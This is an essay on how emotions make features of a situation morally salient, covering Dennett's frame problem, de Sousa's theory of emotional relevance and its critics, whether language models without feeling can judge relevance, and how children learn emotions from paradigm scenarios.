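# Emotions and moral salience: how feeling picks out what matters, and whether systems without feeling can do the same

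## What it means for a feature to stand out morally

A feature of a situation is morally salient when it stands out as morally important. People usually notice such a feature before they make a moral judgement. Someone who has not noticed that a remark hurt a colleague, for example, will not wonder whether to apologise. Philosophers study moral salience as part of moral perception and the theory of emotion, while psychologists and neuroscientists study it as part of attention. Many of them think that people pick out what matters largely through feeling. Language models offer a new way to test that idea, because they discuss moral problems fluently and may well feel nothing.

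Eight people are in a meeting, trying to settle a delivery date. The manager jokes that the new timetable should suit everybody except the ones who go home at three. Most of them laugh. One colleague does go home at three, to collect her son, and she was halfway through objecting to the date when the manager spoke. She stops, looks down at her notes and does not speak for the rest of the hour.

An enormous number of things are true of that room. Her pen is blue, she sits nearer to the window than to the door, and every object on the table is some distance from every other. Yet an observer who describes the meeting to a friend that evening might mention that the joke was at her expense, that she had been objecting, and that she went quiet. The observer picks out these facts without first going through the others and ruling them out.

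### Salience and relevance

A feature is salient to a person when it stands out, drawing their attention without a search. A feature is morally relevant when it bears on what people ought to do, whether or not anyone notices it. A feature can have either property without the other.

Suppose the manager, pleased with the laugh, moves on to the next item. He has missed the silence, which was relevant. Her embarrassment never occurred to him, so he did not weigh it and decide it was trivial. Archer, in *Salience and what matters*, starts from failures of this kind, though one of her examples concerns prudence rather than morality, in which an employee asks to lead a project without noticing the boss's terrible mood. According to *The moral psychology of salience* (2022), much bad conduct happens this way, without faulty reasoning or giving in to temptation.

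Now suppose that the radiator bangs. Everyone looks round, although the noise doesn't matter. Archer borrows a similar case from the philosopher Sebastian Watzl, in which a fire alarm holds your attention even though you know it is only a test. Moral salience can mislead too. The silence may be morally salient to an onlooker who dislikes the manager and takes it as a sign of a slight, when in fact the colleague had just read a worrying message from her son's school.

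Some philosophers also use "salient" to mean relevant. The overview of the topic on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, includes an "objective" sense in which a child's needs are salient even to a parent who neither attends to them nor is ready to. Calling those needs relevant is clearer, because we can then say that the parent did not find them salient even though they were relevant. The overview also distinguishes how salience feels (being pulled towards something, having it in the foreground) from what it does (making a thing more likely to receive attention, or quicker to come to mind). In a machine, only what salience does can be tested straightforwardly.

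In *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, Hutton (2023) distinguishes morally relevant properties, such as someone's wincing in pain, from moral properties, such as an action's being cruel. Morally relevant properties are mostly ordinary facts on which the moral properties depend. Someone can therefore notice that a friend has gone quiet without seeing that anyone has wronged her. Hutton argues that no amount of attention to ordinary facts is enough to perceive moral properties without some further capacity.

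People blame one another for what they fail to notice ("Couldn't you see she'd stopped talking?"), and Archer wants to explain how that can be fair when nobody can simply decide to find something salient. She argues that in such cases, for something to stand out to you is for you to evaluate it, at that moment, as mattering, and that this evaluation grows out of your broader and never quite finished outlook on what matters. This claim is stronger than the definition above, and Archer takes seriously a case that is difficult for it. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder may be unable to follow their child's account of the school day because they are thinking about unwashed hands, even though they understand perfectly well that the hands do not matter. Archer leaves open whether "salience" has two senses here or whether the hands are not properly salient. The weaker definition avoids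 that choice, and it leaves the relation between salience and valuing to be investigated rather than settled by definition. Archer's account relies on evaluation and does not appeal to emotion.

Emotion is hard to define. *Foundations of Emotion* (Tappolet, 2025) describes emotions as typically felt experiences, often with strong motivations, that arise from things of concern to the person. The colleague's embarrassment would normally include an unpleasant feeling, a flush, a lowered gaze, an urge to hide and an interpretation of the joke as a put-down. Theorists disagree about which of these parts are essential to an emotion. Affect is the general name for feelings, moods and emotions, including their bodily and motivational aspects. Appraisal is the rapid evaluation of an event against one's own concerns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018), the psychologist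 Magda Arnold introduced the notion to explain how emotions start. It explains why one event can stir different emotions in different people. In this case, the manager appraises his joke as a success, while the colleague appraises it as a slight.

### Three claims about emotion

The claim that emotions show us what matters can be causal, epistemic or constitutive. People often treat evidence for one version as evidence for another.

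The causal claim is that emotions direct attention. Hutton suggests that an emotion first captures attention, then keeps it on the object while the person takes in more and revises the appraisal in light of what they find. For example, a neighbour at the table feels slightly uneasy at the silence, looks across, sees the colleague smiling at her phone, and stops feeling uneasy. Hutton acknowledges that something had to register the silence before there could be any unease about it, so some monitoring must already be going on below the level of attention. It is therefore more plausible that emotion amplifies and steers a selection that something else began than that it does all of the selecting. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa gives emotion a much larger part, while Toribio (2024) would give it a smaller one, arguing in *Seeing Wrongness* that cognitive processes chiefly explain the evidence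 for people's sensitivity to morally salient features.

Experiments can provide fairly direct evidence about the causal claim. A researcher can change someone's emotion while keeping the scene the same and record where they look, or study people in whom an emotion is weak or absent and find out what they miss. Kauppinen (2012) reviews similar evidence about moral judgement in *Sentimentalism*, and his cautions apply here too. Brain imaging may show activity in emotional areas while people judge, but the emotion could have caused the judgement, followed from it or formed part of it. Inducing disgust may make verdicts harsher, but rationalists never denied that emotions influence verdicts, and have traditionally regarded them as a source of distortion. Evidence from people who lack an emotion is stronger, because the lack should make no difference if reasoning were sufficient. Even then, an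 injury or disorder rarely removes one emotion and leaves everything else intact.

The epistemic claim, that emotions direct attention well enough to reveal what matters, does not follow from the causal claim. Jealousy, for example, directs attention very effectively, but mostly to things that are not there. Hutton calls an emotion fitting when its object has the property that goes with the emotion, so guilt is fitting when the person is culpable for a wrong. He admits that nothing guarantees fitting emotions in any given person. His case rests on people whose upbringing has trained their emotions well, and on their ability to discount emotions that show signs of being unfitting. Someone might have a hundred emotional reactions, thirty of them unfitting. In twenty-five of those thirty, there is some sign that the reaction is off (she is tired, or she has never liked the manager), and she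 discounts it. If she discounts none of the others, she is left with seventy-five reactions, of which seventy are fitting. The numbers are invented, but they show how beliefs based on emotion could be right over nine times in ten when the emotions themselves are right only seven times in ten, provided people are good at spotting the signs.

Hutton's most striking case is Leo Tolstoy, who as a young man believed that social progress could justify executions, then watched one in Paris and came away certain that no theory could justify them. Tolstoy already knew what a guillotine does, so Hutton concludes that through horror he learned something his beliefs had hidden. The case shows that an emotion can overturn a moral theory instead of merely applying it, but not that the resulting view is correct, since a man converted to the opposite view by a parade could tell a similar story.

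To test the epistemic claim, researchers would therefore have to compare what emotions pick out with an independent standard of relevance, and it is not obvious where to get one. If the standard comes from a researcher's own emotional reactions, agreement shows only that two people react alike. The best test cases are probably those in which later information shows that a reaction was mistaken, as the message from the school does, or in which almost everyone agrees on what is at stake.

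The constitutive claim is that nothing would count as mattering without emotions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) treats theories of this kind as logically independent of theories about what causes or justifies moral judgements. In the crudest version, an act is wrong because people disapprove of it, which implies that an undetected murder is not wrong. A second version appeals to what people would disapprove of if they knew about it. But then slavery would become right if people came to approve of it, when surely the people would have become worse. A third version appeals to the reactions of an ideal observer. If it describes the observer in moral terms, it presupposes the moral facts that it should explain; if it uses non-moral terms, it is unclear why anyone should defer to the observer's reactions. Other philosophers hold that a wrong act is one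 that merits a certain response, such as resentment. This avoids the problems with murder and slavery but leaves "merits" unexplained.

Brain scans will not decide among these positions, which depend on hypothetical cases like the ones just given. Experiments are more useful for testing a related thesis, that judging something wrong consists partly in having an emotion. Someone who sincerely judged the joke wrong but felt nothing would count against that thesis, provided that everyone could agree on what distinguishes a sincere judgement from a repeated phrase.

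Even if the constitutive claim is true, a system without feelings might recognize what matters. Suppose that for an insult to matter is simply for it to merit people's resentment. Because the resentment is people's and not the system's, a system that never resented anything might still learn which remarks merit it, much as a colour-blind person can use a spectrometer to sort red cloth from green. One would have to test how well it does this, and whether it can do so outside familiar cases.

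### Systems without feeling

"Affectless" can mean that a system has no felt emotion or, more strongly, that it has no state that functions like one. Such a state would interrupt what the system is doing, make some features salient, keep them salient and incline the system to act. When a warehouse robot's low-battery signal halts its task and sends it to the charger, the robot presumably feels nothing, but the signal functions a little like hunger. Theorists who identify emotions with feelings would deny that the robot has anything like an emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that others identify emotions with causes of readiness to act "which may or may not be felt", and Tappolet lists as an open question whether artificial systems could have emotions without being able to experience anything.

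If a system that felt nothing reliably picked out the slighted colleague, it would show that felt emotion isn't necessary for the task. Some state that serves the same function as emotion might still be necessary, and ruling that out would require showing that no such state was operating in the system. Researchers have found directions in language models' internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts, so we can't safely assume that these models lack such states.

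A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of human writing. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and training adjusts its numerical parameters to make the actual continuation more probable. Developers then train the model on preferred behaviour. People, or other models that follow written guidelines, rate or compare answers, and training shifts the parameters towards the answers that score well. Human ideas of importance enter at both stages. Writers have already selected what to include, since people who write about a meeting put in the joke and the silence and leave out the distance from the pen to the window. Raters later prefer answers that mention what they think matters.

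These models contain a mechanism unhelpfully named "attention". When the model updates its representation of one word, it uses learned parameters to compute a score *s* for each word it can draw on. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from those words in proportion. For word *i*, the weight on word *j* is exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(*s*ᵢₖ) over all the available words *k*. The model repeats this calculation many times, in parallel and in successive layers. A large weight does not show that the model treats the word as important, since even a comma can receive one. Judging what is salient to a language model requires looking at which features it raises, or which alter its answer, when nobody has pointed to them.

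We can use cases like the meeting to test whether such a system reproduces human patterns of salience. The model may have learned from thousands of stories that silence after a joke tends to matter. But a good test result would not settle the harder question of whether anything determines what is salient to the model in a situation unlike any story, where the wording gives no hint and people have not yet settled what to look for.

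## Why a machine cannot tell what to ignore, and de Sousa's answer

Someone watching the meeting picks out the joke and the silence without first ruling out everything else. It is hard to explain how people do this, and harder to build a machine that does it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the difficulty in his 1984 paper *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about three robots.

The first robot, R1, has a spare battery in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the key, works out that the battery is on a wagon, and pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had that fact in its memory but did not infer that moving the wagon would also move the bomb. Its designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. R1D1 has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting to prove that the wheels will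 turn more times than there are wheels, when the bomb goes off. The next model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. When its designers shout at it for sitting idle outside the room, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant implications and putting each one on a list, and the bomb goes off again.

As far as the story goes, R2D1 sorts its implications correctly. It fails because it has to examine each one before dismissing it, and there are always more to examine. People usually ignore the colour of the walls without considering it at all.

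### What logic has solved

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the term "frame problem" in 1969 for a narrower problem in describing actions in formal logic, where a system can infer only what its premises imply. Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, gives the example of a system that makes a phone call. Unless its premises imply that dialling a number leaves the number unchanged, the system cannot infer that it can dial the same number tomorrow. The programmer can add a "frame axiom" for this, but because most actions leave most things unchanged, a system with 100 actions and 1,000 changeable facts might need almost 100,000 such axioms.

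Logicians now have several ways round this, which all assume that things stay as they are unless something changes them. In the version that Raymond Reiter published in 1991, the programmer lists the actions that would make a fact *F* true or false, assumes that the list is complete, and writes one rule for *F*:

*F* holds after action *a* if and only if *a* makes *F* true, or *F* held before and *a* does not make it false.

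A thousand facts then need roughly a thousand rules.

This would have solved only part of R1D1's problem. Pulling a wagon does not affect the colour of the walls, so the rule for colour is enough to conclude that the colour stays the same. But pulling the wagon does turn its wheels and take the bomb out of the room. The logic can represent both effects, but nothing in it marks the one involving the bomb as the one to worry about.

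Seager recounts an argument about this gap in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor invented the "fridgeon", any particle that exists while his refrigerator is on. Plugging in the refrigerator therefore changes every particle in the universe, and the assumption that most things stay the same fails. Hayes replied that researchers in artificial intelligence were looking for a notation, not for content. That is a fair defence of the logic, but someone still has to decide that fridgeons are not worth tracking.

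Dennett used "frame problem" for the wider difficulty, which Hayes called "the whole pudding", of finding what is relevant without first examining everything that is not. He thought this was everyone's problem, not only that of robot builders. When he makes himself a midnight snack, he relies on knowing that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, that a hand holding the mayonnaise jar cannot also spread the mayonnaise, and that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives, but he doesn't go through these facts. Yet if somebody had told him that the turkey was poisoned, he would have stopped. His knowledge must somehow be available when it matters without getting in the way the rest of the time. This has to happen quickly, because, as Dennett remarks, a creature that could solve any problem, but only in a million years, would not be intelligent at all.

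### De Sousa's argument

Ronald de Sousa proposed in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that emotions are how people escape the robots' predicament. Majeed, in *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, examines the proposal closely. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone deciding what to do or believe has to use a small part of what they know, draw a few of the possible inferences, and then stop.
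2. Reason alone does not fix what to attend to, which inferences to draw or when to stop. Logic settles whether a conclusion follows, but not whether it is worth drawing, and a person who checked every item of knowledge for relevance would have to retrieve every item.
3. An emotion limits all of this for a time. It narrows the information that the person takes into account, the inferences they draw and the options they treat as live.
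4. Emotions therefore do work that reason needs and cannot do for itself.

Majeed gives several reasons for the second step. Checking each item might demand more mental capacity than people have, or more time than they have when facing a mugger. And if the possible inferences are infinite, as de Sousa sometimes suggests, no finite time would be enough. Milona, in *What “Values” Are Emotions About?*, adds de Sousa's comparison of humans with God and ants. God is aware of every truth at once and does not need to reason, and an ant responds to only a few kinds of information, so neither has the problem. Humans have it because they know a great deal and must reason about it.

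Milona's example of the third step is an employee deciding whether to take time off next month for a family holiday. She could trace the possible consequences of each choice indefinitely. But she fears her boss's reaction and looks forward to the time with her family, so those are the things she thinks about. According to Majeed, this happens because emotions feel good or bad and, in doing so, present their objects as good or bad. People are drawn to whatever an emotion presents in this way and neglect the rest.

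Milona argues that an emotion must present something more specific than that, namely a reason to act. If the employee's fear presented her boss's annoyance only as something that merits fear, she would still have to work out how much that counts against a holiday that merits enthusiasm, and her search for relevant considerations would start again. If both emotions present her with reasons, she can at least compare them. This seems right, although the strength of a feeling may not match the weight of the reason. For example, she may dread her boss far more than anything the boss could do would justify.

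The fourth step also doesn't follow from the third. If emotions limit the search, they do something useful that logic does not, but something else might be able to do it too. Silenzi (2026), in *El problema del marco en la cognición, las emociones y la toma*, reports an objection of this sort from the philosopher Markus Wild, who points out that people also narrow their options by tossing a coin, asking a friend or following a rule such as "never change a winning team". The employee, for example, could do what she did last year.

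### The comparison with perception

De Sousa draws on perception to explain how emotions limit the search. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one ends in closed arrowheads and the other in open ones. They still look unequal after you measure them. Fodor argued that this happens because the part of the visual system that works out length has no access to what the person believes. He called such a system "informationally encapsulated", meaning that it can use only its own small store of information. The frame problem hardly arises for it, because it has so little to search.

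According to de Sousa, emotions "temporarily mimic" this encapsulation. Someone may sincerely judge the neighbours' dog to be harmless and still fear it, much as the illusion persists after she has checked it with a ruler.

Majeed accepts that some emotions are encapsulated but denies that encapsulation explains how they fix relevance. Fear can arise by a fast route that bypasses what the person knows, or by another that draws on background knowledge. In both cases it feels bad and directs attention to a threat, so it can direct attention without encapsulation. Encapsulation also shuts out only background beliefs. It does not reduce what comes in through the senses, and in the meeting people mostly select among things they see and hear. Dennett's robots would probably do worse with an encapsulated alarm, since a good escape plan depends on knowing about exits and bombs.

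Majeed thinks encapsulation still has its uses. It makes some reactions very fast, which helps when there is a snake on the path, and it may save a little mental effort. More importantly, it prevents beliefs from overriding an emotion. In his example, a woman devoted to beauty walks down a dark alley where the streetlamp reflects beautifully on the wet pavement. An unfamiliar noise still frightens her, whatever she believes about the good life. The drawback is that a jealous person may be unable to override their jealousy even when it is ruining their relationships.

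Seager reads the comparison more loosely, as requiring only that an emotional reaction end up acting like an encapsulated system, however it came to do so. After years of training, a red light on the instrument panel can terrify a pilot at once, without the pilot having to think back over that training. On this reading, Majeed and de Sousa hold similar views, and the argument about relevance doesn't depend on settling how encapsulated emotions are.

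### Recognising the context

Ransom raises a more serious difficulty in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*. She borrows a distinction from Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008) between finding what is relevant within a context and recognising which context one is in. The lack of milk in the fridge is relevant to someone in the supermarket, but it stops being relevant if an earthquake starts. Ransom compares recognising the context to the problem facing a student who has memorised many formulas and must work out which, if any, applies to a real situation.

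She thinks that emotions can help people find what is relevant within a context but cannot help them recognise the context, because what people feel about most things depends on the context. People welcome a knife when someone is making supper and fear it when someone is making threats. Darwin observed that soup in a beard is disgusting, though neither soup nor a beard is disgusting by itself. The right emotion can arise only once the person has recognised the context, so it comes too late to help with that.

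Ransom considers the reply that some things are good or bad in every context. For example, a rabbit that sees a hawk swooping towards it runs, whatever it was doing. She answers that few things are like this for humans, whose surroundings are more complicated. She adds that running from a hawk is a reflex, whereas the frame problem is about flexible intelligence.

Even within a context, she gives emotions a modest role. Lack of money, not lack of enjoyment, keeps most people from even considering a commute by private helicopter. People make many decisions without feeling much about them. Solving theoretical problems seems to require little emotion, and people often act against their feelings, as when they give up cigarettes they enjoy. She concludes that emotions are at most rules of thumb that work alongside others.

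Barth goes further in *Is There a Place for Emotions in Solutions to the Frame Problem?* and concludes that nothing context-dependent can play a non-trivial role in a solution. If so, emotions couldn't play such a role however much they contribute to thinking, since they depend on context as much as anything does.

However, something can depend on context without a separate process identifying that context first. Seager points out that perception depends on context too. In a well-known illusion, two squares on a chequerboard are exactly the same grey, but one looks lighter because it lies in shadow. Seager attributes the effect to low-level mechanisms that adjust for context as they work, rather than to a separate step that identifies the shadow and then looks up how to correct for it.

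Emotion may work similarly. The neighbour's unease at the silence made her look before she knew whether she was witnessing a humiliation. So a faint and possibly mistaken reaction can help someone recognise the context, provided that what they find can correct the reaction. Ransom suspects that any other mechanism involved would be sufficient without emotion, but here something registered the silence and the unease prompted the search. The example doesn't show how often emotions help, and people mostly seem to know that they are in a supermarket without feeling anything in particular about it.

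### The regress

A similar problem arises for a single feature. As Hutton acknowledges, something must register the silence before the neighbour can feel uneasy about it. If some process must first judge the silence relevant, her unease comes too late to explain how people find what is relevant. If an earlier emotion guides that process, the same question arises about that emotion.

A system can register something without judging it relevant, as a smoke alarm responds to particles in the air without assessing whether fires matter. On Seager's account, evolution and upbringing have linked emotions to certain cues in advance, partly through what de Sousa calls paradigm scenarios, the typical situations in which children learn their emotions. When the cue appears, the emotion follows without a search. This stops the regress, but the emotion is reliable only if the link suits the case at hand,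 and it may not. Seager admits that it is a "big assumption" that emotions direct attention to what is really relevant, and that nobody can yet describe in detail how the brain does it.

Dennett's remarks about David Hume show why that missing detail matters. Hume would say that a child who has been spanked for taking cookies refrains because the idea of the cookie now leads to the idea of pain. But this doesn't explain why the idea of pain makes her refrain rather than pirouette or recite poetry. Saying that she refrains because of what pain means still leaves out how anything in her head produces that effect. The claim that fear makes danger salient is open to the same objection. According to Ransom, Dennett later called de Sousa's proposal promising but regretted that nobody had a concrete scheme for carrying it out.

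Seager thinks de Sousa's theory is stronger because it also explains people's failures. In his example, taken from a website that collects stories of fatal foolishness, a man cleaning a fuel tanker wanted to check the water level, found it too dark to see, and lit a cigarette lighter. The inference he missed was easy, so weak logic is not a good explanation. Perhaps he had cleaned so many tankers that they no longer frightened him. But if the theory fits both his mistake and other people's caution, it needs to predict who will make the mistake, and Seager's version doesn't do that yet.

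Silenzi finds another way of stopping the regress in the work of Catherine Elgin and Christopher Hookway. People who act on an emotion do not usually ask what justifies relying on it, so they need no further rule. Hookway applies this to a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone has examined it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet everyone expects the next one to be green. Hookway thinks that people cannot fully state the rule they are following here, and that they reasonably rely on one generalisation feeling right and the other not.

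This explains why people stop asking, but not why they stop in the right place. Daniel Dohrn, another critic whom Silenzi discusses, asks why an emotion should do any better than a random process. The best reply is probably that emotions, unlike random processes, can change in response to past mistakes. When people or their ancestors regularly feared the wrong things, they suffered for it, and some of those fears changed as a result. This gives some reason to trust emotions in circumstances like those that shaped them, and much less reason elsewhere.

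Silenzi herself thinks emotions guarantee a prompt selection of information but not an adequate one, because they may discard the wrong part. She was less guarded in *El rol de las emociones a la hora de resolver el problema* (2019), which argued that emotions offer the tools needed to explain how people solve the problem. Seager describes a case that involves no emotion but shows how a system can be prompt without being adequate. The emergency brake on an experimental Uber car often engaged needlessly, for instance because of a plastic bag on the road. The brake was therefore out of use when the car hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across the highway.

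Emotion does not guarantee even promptness. The employee who fears her boss may lie awake imagining new ways the holiday could go wrong. Her anxiety has narrowed her subject but multiplied the consequences she considers, which is close to what happened to R1D1.

### Whether language models have overtaken the problem

If someone asks a current language model for help making a sandwich with turkey that has been in the fridge for nine days, it will usually mention the turkey's age, and it will not add that mayonnaise doesn't damage knives. The programs Dennett had in mind could do nothing like this outside small artificial domains. Seager's more recent evidence is also out of date. His examples come from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. It could solve *x* + 4 = 10 but answered 50,000 when the equation was *x* + 40,000 = 100,000, and it named Queen Elizabeth as president of the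 United States in 1600. Current models rarely have trouble with questions like these.

They also avoid R2D1's failure, because a language model does not go through its knowledge one item at a time and list what is irrelevant. What it learned in training is spread across its parameters, and the amount of calculation for each new word depends on the size of the model and the length of the text, not on how many facts might bear on the question. It also doesn't have to identify the context before looking up what matters there. Each layer of the calculation builds on the one before, so the interpretation of a situation and the influence of its details can develop together. Ransom argued that there are too many possible contexts for anyone to specify rules of relevance for them all, but training gave language models a workable substitute without anyone specifying such rules.

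The person who writes the request may nevertheless have already solved much of the problem for the model. If someone describes R1's situation in four sentences, the model will probably point out that the bomb is on the wagon. But the description mentions little besides a battery, a wagon and a bomb, so the writer has already left out nearly everything irrelevant. The model's training text also very probably included Dennett's story. A robot in a real room would have to find the bomb among everything its cameras recorded. Models that accept photographs get less help in selecting what is relevant, although a photographer also chooses where to point the camera.

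Fodor claimed that computers cannot match human judgements of relevance, and Silenzi asks what this means. It could be a mathematical claim that no computer could ever perform the task, or a claim that computers do not perform it as quickly and as well as people do. Language models make the mathematical claim hard to believe, at least for ordinary conversation. Researchers have to test the second claim case by case, and the most informative cases are those in which nobody has selected the details beforehand.

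Even if these models feel nothing, emotion may have contributed to their success, and that success does not show that people could manage without emotion. The models learned from what human writers had selected, and if de Sousa is right, the writers selected it partly by feeling. The models could use those selections without being able to make them on their own.

De Sousa's thesis is therefore most defensible as a claim about one way people cope with knowing too much. Emotions often narrow what people notice, infer and consider. They can do so without being encapsulated, and they sometimes help people recognise what kind of situation they are in. The stronger thesis, that reason would be helpless without emotions, fails because habits and rules of thumb can also end a search. How well an emotion picks out what is relevant depends on how it became linked to its cues, so explaining why it is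 fast does not show how well it does this.

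## How a child learns what an emotion is about

De Sousa thinks that people learn each emotion from a few typical situations, which he calls paradigm scenarios. *Mediated Reading of Children's Literature as Paradigmatic Scenario to Develop Emotional Competence* (Riquelme and Munita, 2017) quotes the passage of his 1987 book that explains the idea. A scenario has two parts. One is a type of situation, which supplies the emotion's characteristic objects, the things it is typically about. The other is a set of "normal" responses to it, where normality is at first a biological matter "and then very quickly becomes a cultural one".

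Suppose Nora, who is two, is feeding a toy horse when her brother takes it. She screams, grabs his sleeve and tries to bite him. Their father hurries over, frowns along with her and says, "You're cross because he took your horse. Tell him you were playing with it. We don't bite." Her brother gives the horse back.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps to separate the things Nora's anger is about. Its target is her brother. It is also about the fact that he took the horse. And, on the usual account of anger, it presents what he did as a slight. At two, Nora probably has little grasp of slights, and she may scream just as loudly at a drawer that sticks. Over the next few years, adults will teach her what anger is about, as well as what to call it, by saying things like "He didn't see you had it" and "That was mean, he did it on purpose".

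Nobody had to teach Nora to scream. Sears and Repetti (2014) studied children's anger as it arose at home and found that angry children behaved differently depending on the cause, in ways that looked like attempts to get what they needed. If that is right, Nora's father is redirecting a response that already has a purpose, by giving her a sentence that may work as well as biting to get the horse back.

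Nora's father frowns mostly to stop the biting, but his frown also plays a part in what she learns. *Natural Pedagogy and Emotions*, a post on the Brains blog, argues that parents who mirror a young child's emotions are not exactly teaching, because they have no clear intention to teach. The exchange is more like a negotiation, in which parent and child respond to each other.

Few would dispute that children learn the word "cross" in this way. De Sousa makes the more ambitious claim that the scenario stays with Nora and affects what she notices as an adult. Thirty years later she is an architect, and a colleague tells a client that moving the stairs would bring light into the hall. That was her idea, and she sent him a sketch on Tuesday. Nobody has taken anything out of her hands, but she feels insulted. She notices that he says "I" and that he doesn't look at her. She remembers that he left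 her off an email last week, which hadn't bothered her at the time. She barely registers that the client had asked for a quick answer. On de Sousa's account, Nora is interpreting the meeting through the old scenario, which changes what she attends to and what she infers.

De Sousa's earlier entry on emotion for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with *Othello*. Iago draws Othello's attention to his wife's friendship with Cassio and to a lost handkerchief, suggests some questions, and leaves him to reach the conclusions himself. Othello finds them compelling, though he would not have thought of them before on the same evidence.

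### Learning from stories

According to de Sousa, scenarios come first from the daily life of small children. Stories, art and culture then reinforce them, and literature later supplements and refines them. At four, Nora hears about three bears who come home to find somebody has eaten their porridge, and learns that a person can be angry with someone who isn't there. At sixteen she reads *Pride and Prejudice*, whose heroine resents a man partly for a rude remark he made and partly for an injustice she wrongly believes he committed.

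These stories affect an anger that Nora already has. Riquelme and Munita quote the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that the emotions people feel at invented events are entirely real. They also point out that a child usually hears their first stories from an adult, whose pauses and facial expressions help convey the emotions in the story. Their essay is theoretical and does not test whether reading this way improves children's emotional lives.

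A language model learns from stories without having had a childhood. De Sousa counts text as a source of scenarios, and text describes both parts of a scenario, the situation and the response. But in his sequence, stories come later, and they reinforce and refine responses the child already has. The model learns when people scream and what others think of them for it, but its training does not start from a scream of its own. Developers later shape its responses by scoring its answers, which is a little like telling a child "We don't bite", but the responses they shape originally came from text.

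In a note to *The rationality of emotions* (1979), de Sousa wonders how far literature can invent scenarios that produce "authentic" emotions when readers apply them to their own lives. Another note, about psychoanalysts, suggests what a learner without the natural response might lack. An analyst can fit a patient's situation to a familiar scenario, such as an Oedipal problem, and infer "by the book" what follows. Or the analyst can feel an emotion that seems to come from some scenario and let that emotion guide the inferences. De Sousa says good analysts aim to work by feeling, though he thinks this is very risky for anyone whose own analysis has not succeeded.

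A learner that has only the stories can rely on them, and with enough stories it may do very well. But unless something inside it functions like a feeling, it would probably have more trouble when no familiar scenario clearly applies and a person would have to go by how the situation feels.

### Learning from other people's faces

Children and other animals also learn what matters by watching how others react. Sorce, Emde, Campos and Klinnert (1985), in *Maternal Emotional Signaling*, tested one-year-olds on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over a surface that drops away halfway across. They set the drop at about 30 centimetres. Infants showed no clear avoidance of a drop this size but often looked up at their mothers. Each mother stood at the far side, near a toy, and held one facial expression. Fourteen of 19 infants crossed when the mother showed joy, 11 of 15 when she showed interest,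 6 of 18 when she showed sadness, 2 of 18 when she showed anger and none of 17 when she showed fear.

By their first birthday, infants use another person's emotion to decide what to make of something uncertain, which psychologists call social referencing. It is less clear how well they understand the emotion. Anger is an odd reaction to a drop, yet an angry face stopped them almost as reliably as a fearful one, so they may have taken both simply as warnings. Infants relied less on their mothers' faces when there was no drop. Few looked up, and those who saw a fearful face hesitated but crossed anyway. The experiment measured only whether an infant crossed at the time, so it does not show that any of them learned a lasting fear.

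Cook and Mineka (1989) did find learning of that kind, in *Observational Conditioning of Fear*. They edited videotapes of frightened rhesus monkeys so that the monkeys seemed to be reacting to a toy snake, a toy crocodile, some flowers or a toy rabbit. Other monkeys each watched one version over 12 sessions. Those that saw the snake or the crocodile became afraid of it, but those that saw the flowers or the rabbit did not. In 1990, the same researchers found that monkeys learned to use videotaped snakes and flowers as cues for food at about the same rate, which suggests that flowers are not simply harder for monkeys to learn about.

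A frightened companion was therefore not enough to make the monkeys afraid. They learned to fear some things more readily than others, which is good evidence for the biological side of de Sousa's account, at least for fear. It is much weaker evidence about anger. Nora may well have been born ready to object when somebody grabs what she is holding, but she had to learn what it means to take credit for an idea.

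Training does not give a language model any such readiness, because it rewards correct prediction of text on any subject. A model trained only on stories in which people fled from flowers and petted snakes would presumably describe flowers as alarming. Actual models describe snakes that way because the people who wrote their training text tend to find snakes alarming.

### Whether the anger comes before the concept

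The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett would object that the example treats Nora as angry before her father names her anger. Barrett holds that people construct emotions by applying concepts to sensations. In her view, before Nora has any concept of anger, she has only what psychologists call core affect, a feeling that is more or less pleasant and more or less agitated. Nora's is unpleasant and highly agitated. It becomes anger when she categorises it as anger, and it might have become fear if she had applied a different concept.

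One reason to take Barrett's theory seriously is that researchers have not convincingly shown that each emotion has its own pattern of expression, bodily change and brain activity, although some reviews are more favourable to the idea. Angry people, for example, may shout, cry or go quiet. Critics reply that Barrett confuses having an emotion with labelling it. After the meeting Nora might sincerely say that she is just tired when she is furious, and it is hard to see how she could be wrong if her emotion depends on how she categorises it. Critics also object that the theory leaves infants and animals without emotions. Barrett has replied to these criticisms, and their force depends largely on how little it takes to have a concept. The psychologist James Russell avoids the problem by holding that people need the concept of anger to realise that they are angry, but not to be angry.

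The evidence from monkeys doesn't settle the matter. The monkeys learned to fear snakes without having a word for fear, but a constructionist can say that they learned defensive behaviour, and that nobody knows whether they felt anything like human fear.

De Sousa could accept much of Barrett's view. If Nora starts out with unspecific distress, her scenarios become more important, because without them she would have no anger at all. But he would have to give up the idea that her response was already anger before other people shaped it. In *The Rationality of Emotion* (Price, 2018), an interview about his book of the same title, de Sousa says that constructionists have much to teach. People ascribe emotions, even to themselves, based partly on half-conscious assumptions about how they are supposed to respond. A woman who grew up hearing that girls don't get angry may tell herself that she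 is hurt.

*Moral Emotions* resists the more extreme view that people are born with little more than a capacity for pleasure and pain and that social conventions supply the rest. It points out that emotions could then serve only a conventional morality, which people would have little room to disagree with. The essay also describes a view on which emotions are more like language. Children learn to speak from the people around them, but they end up saying things those people never said.

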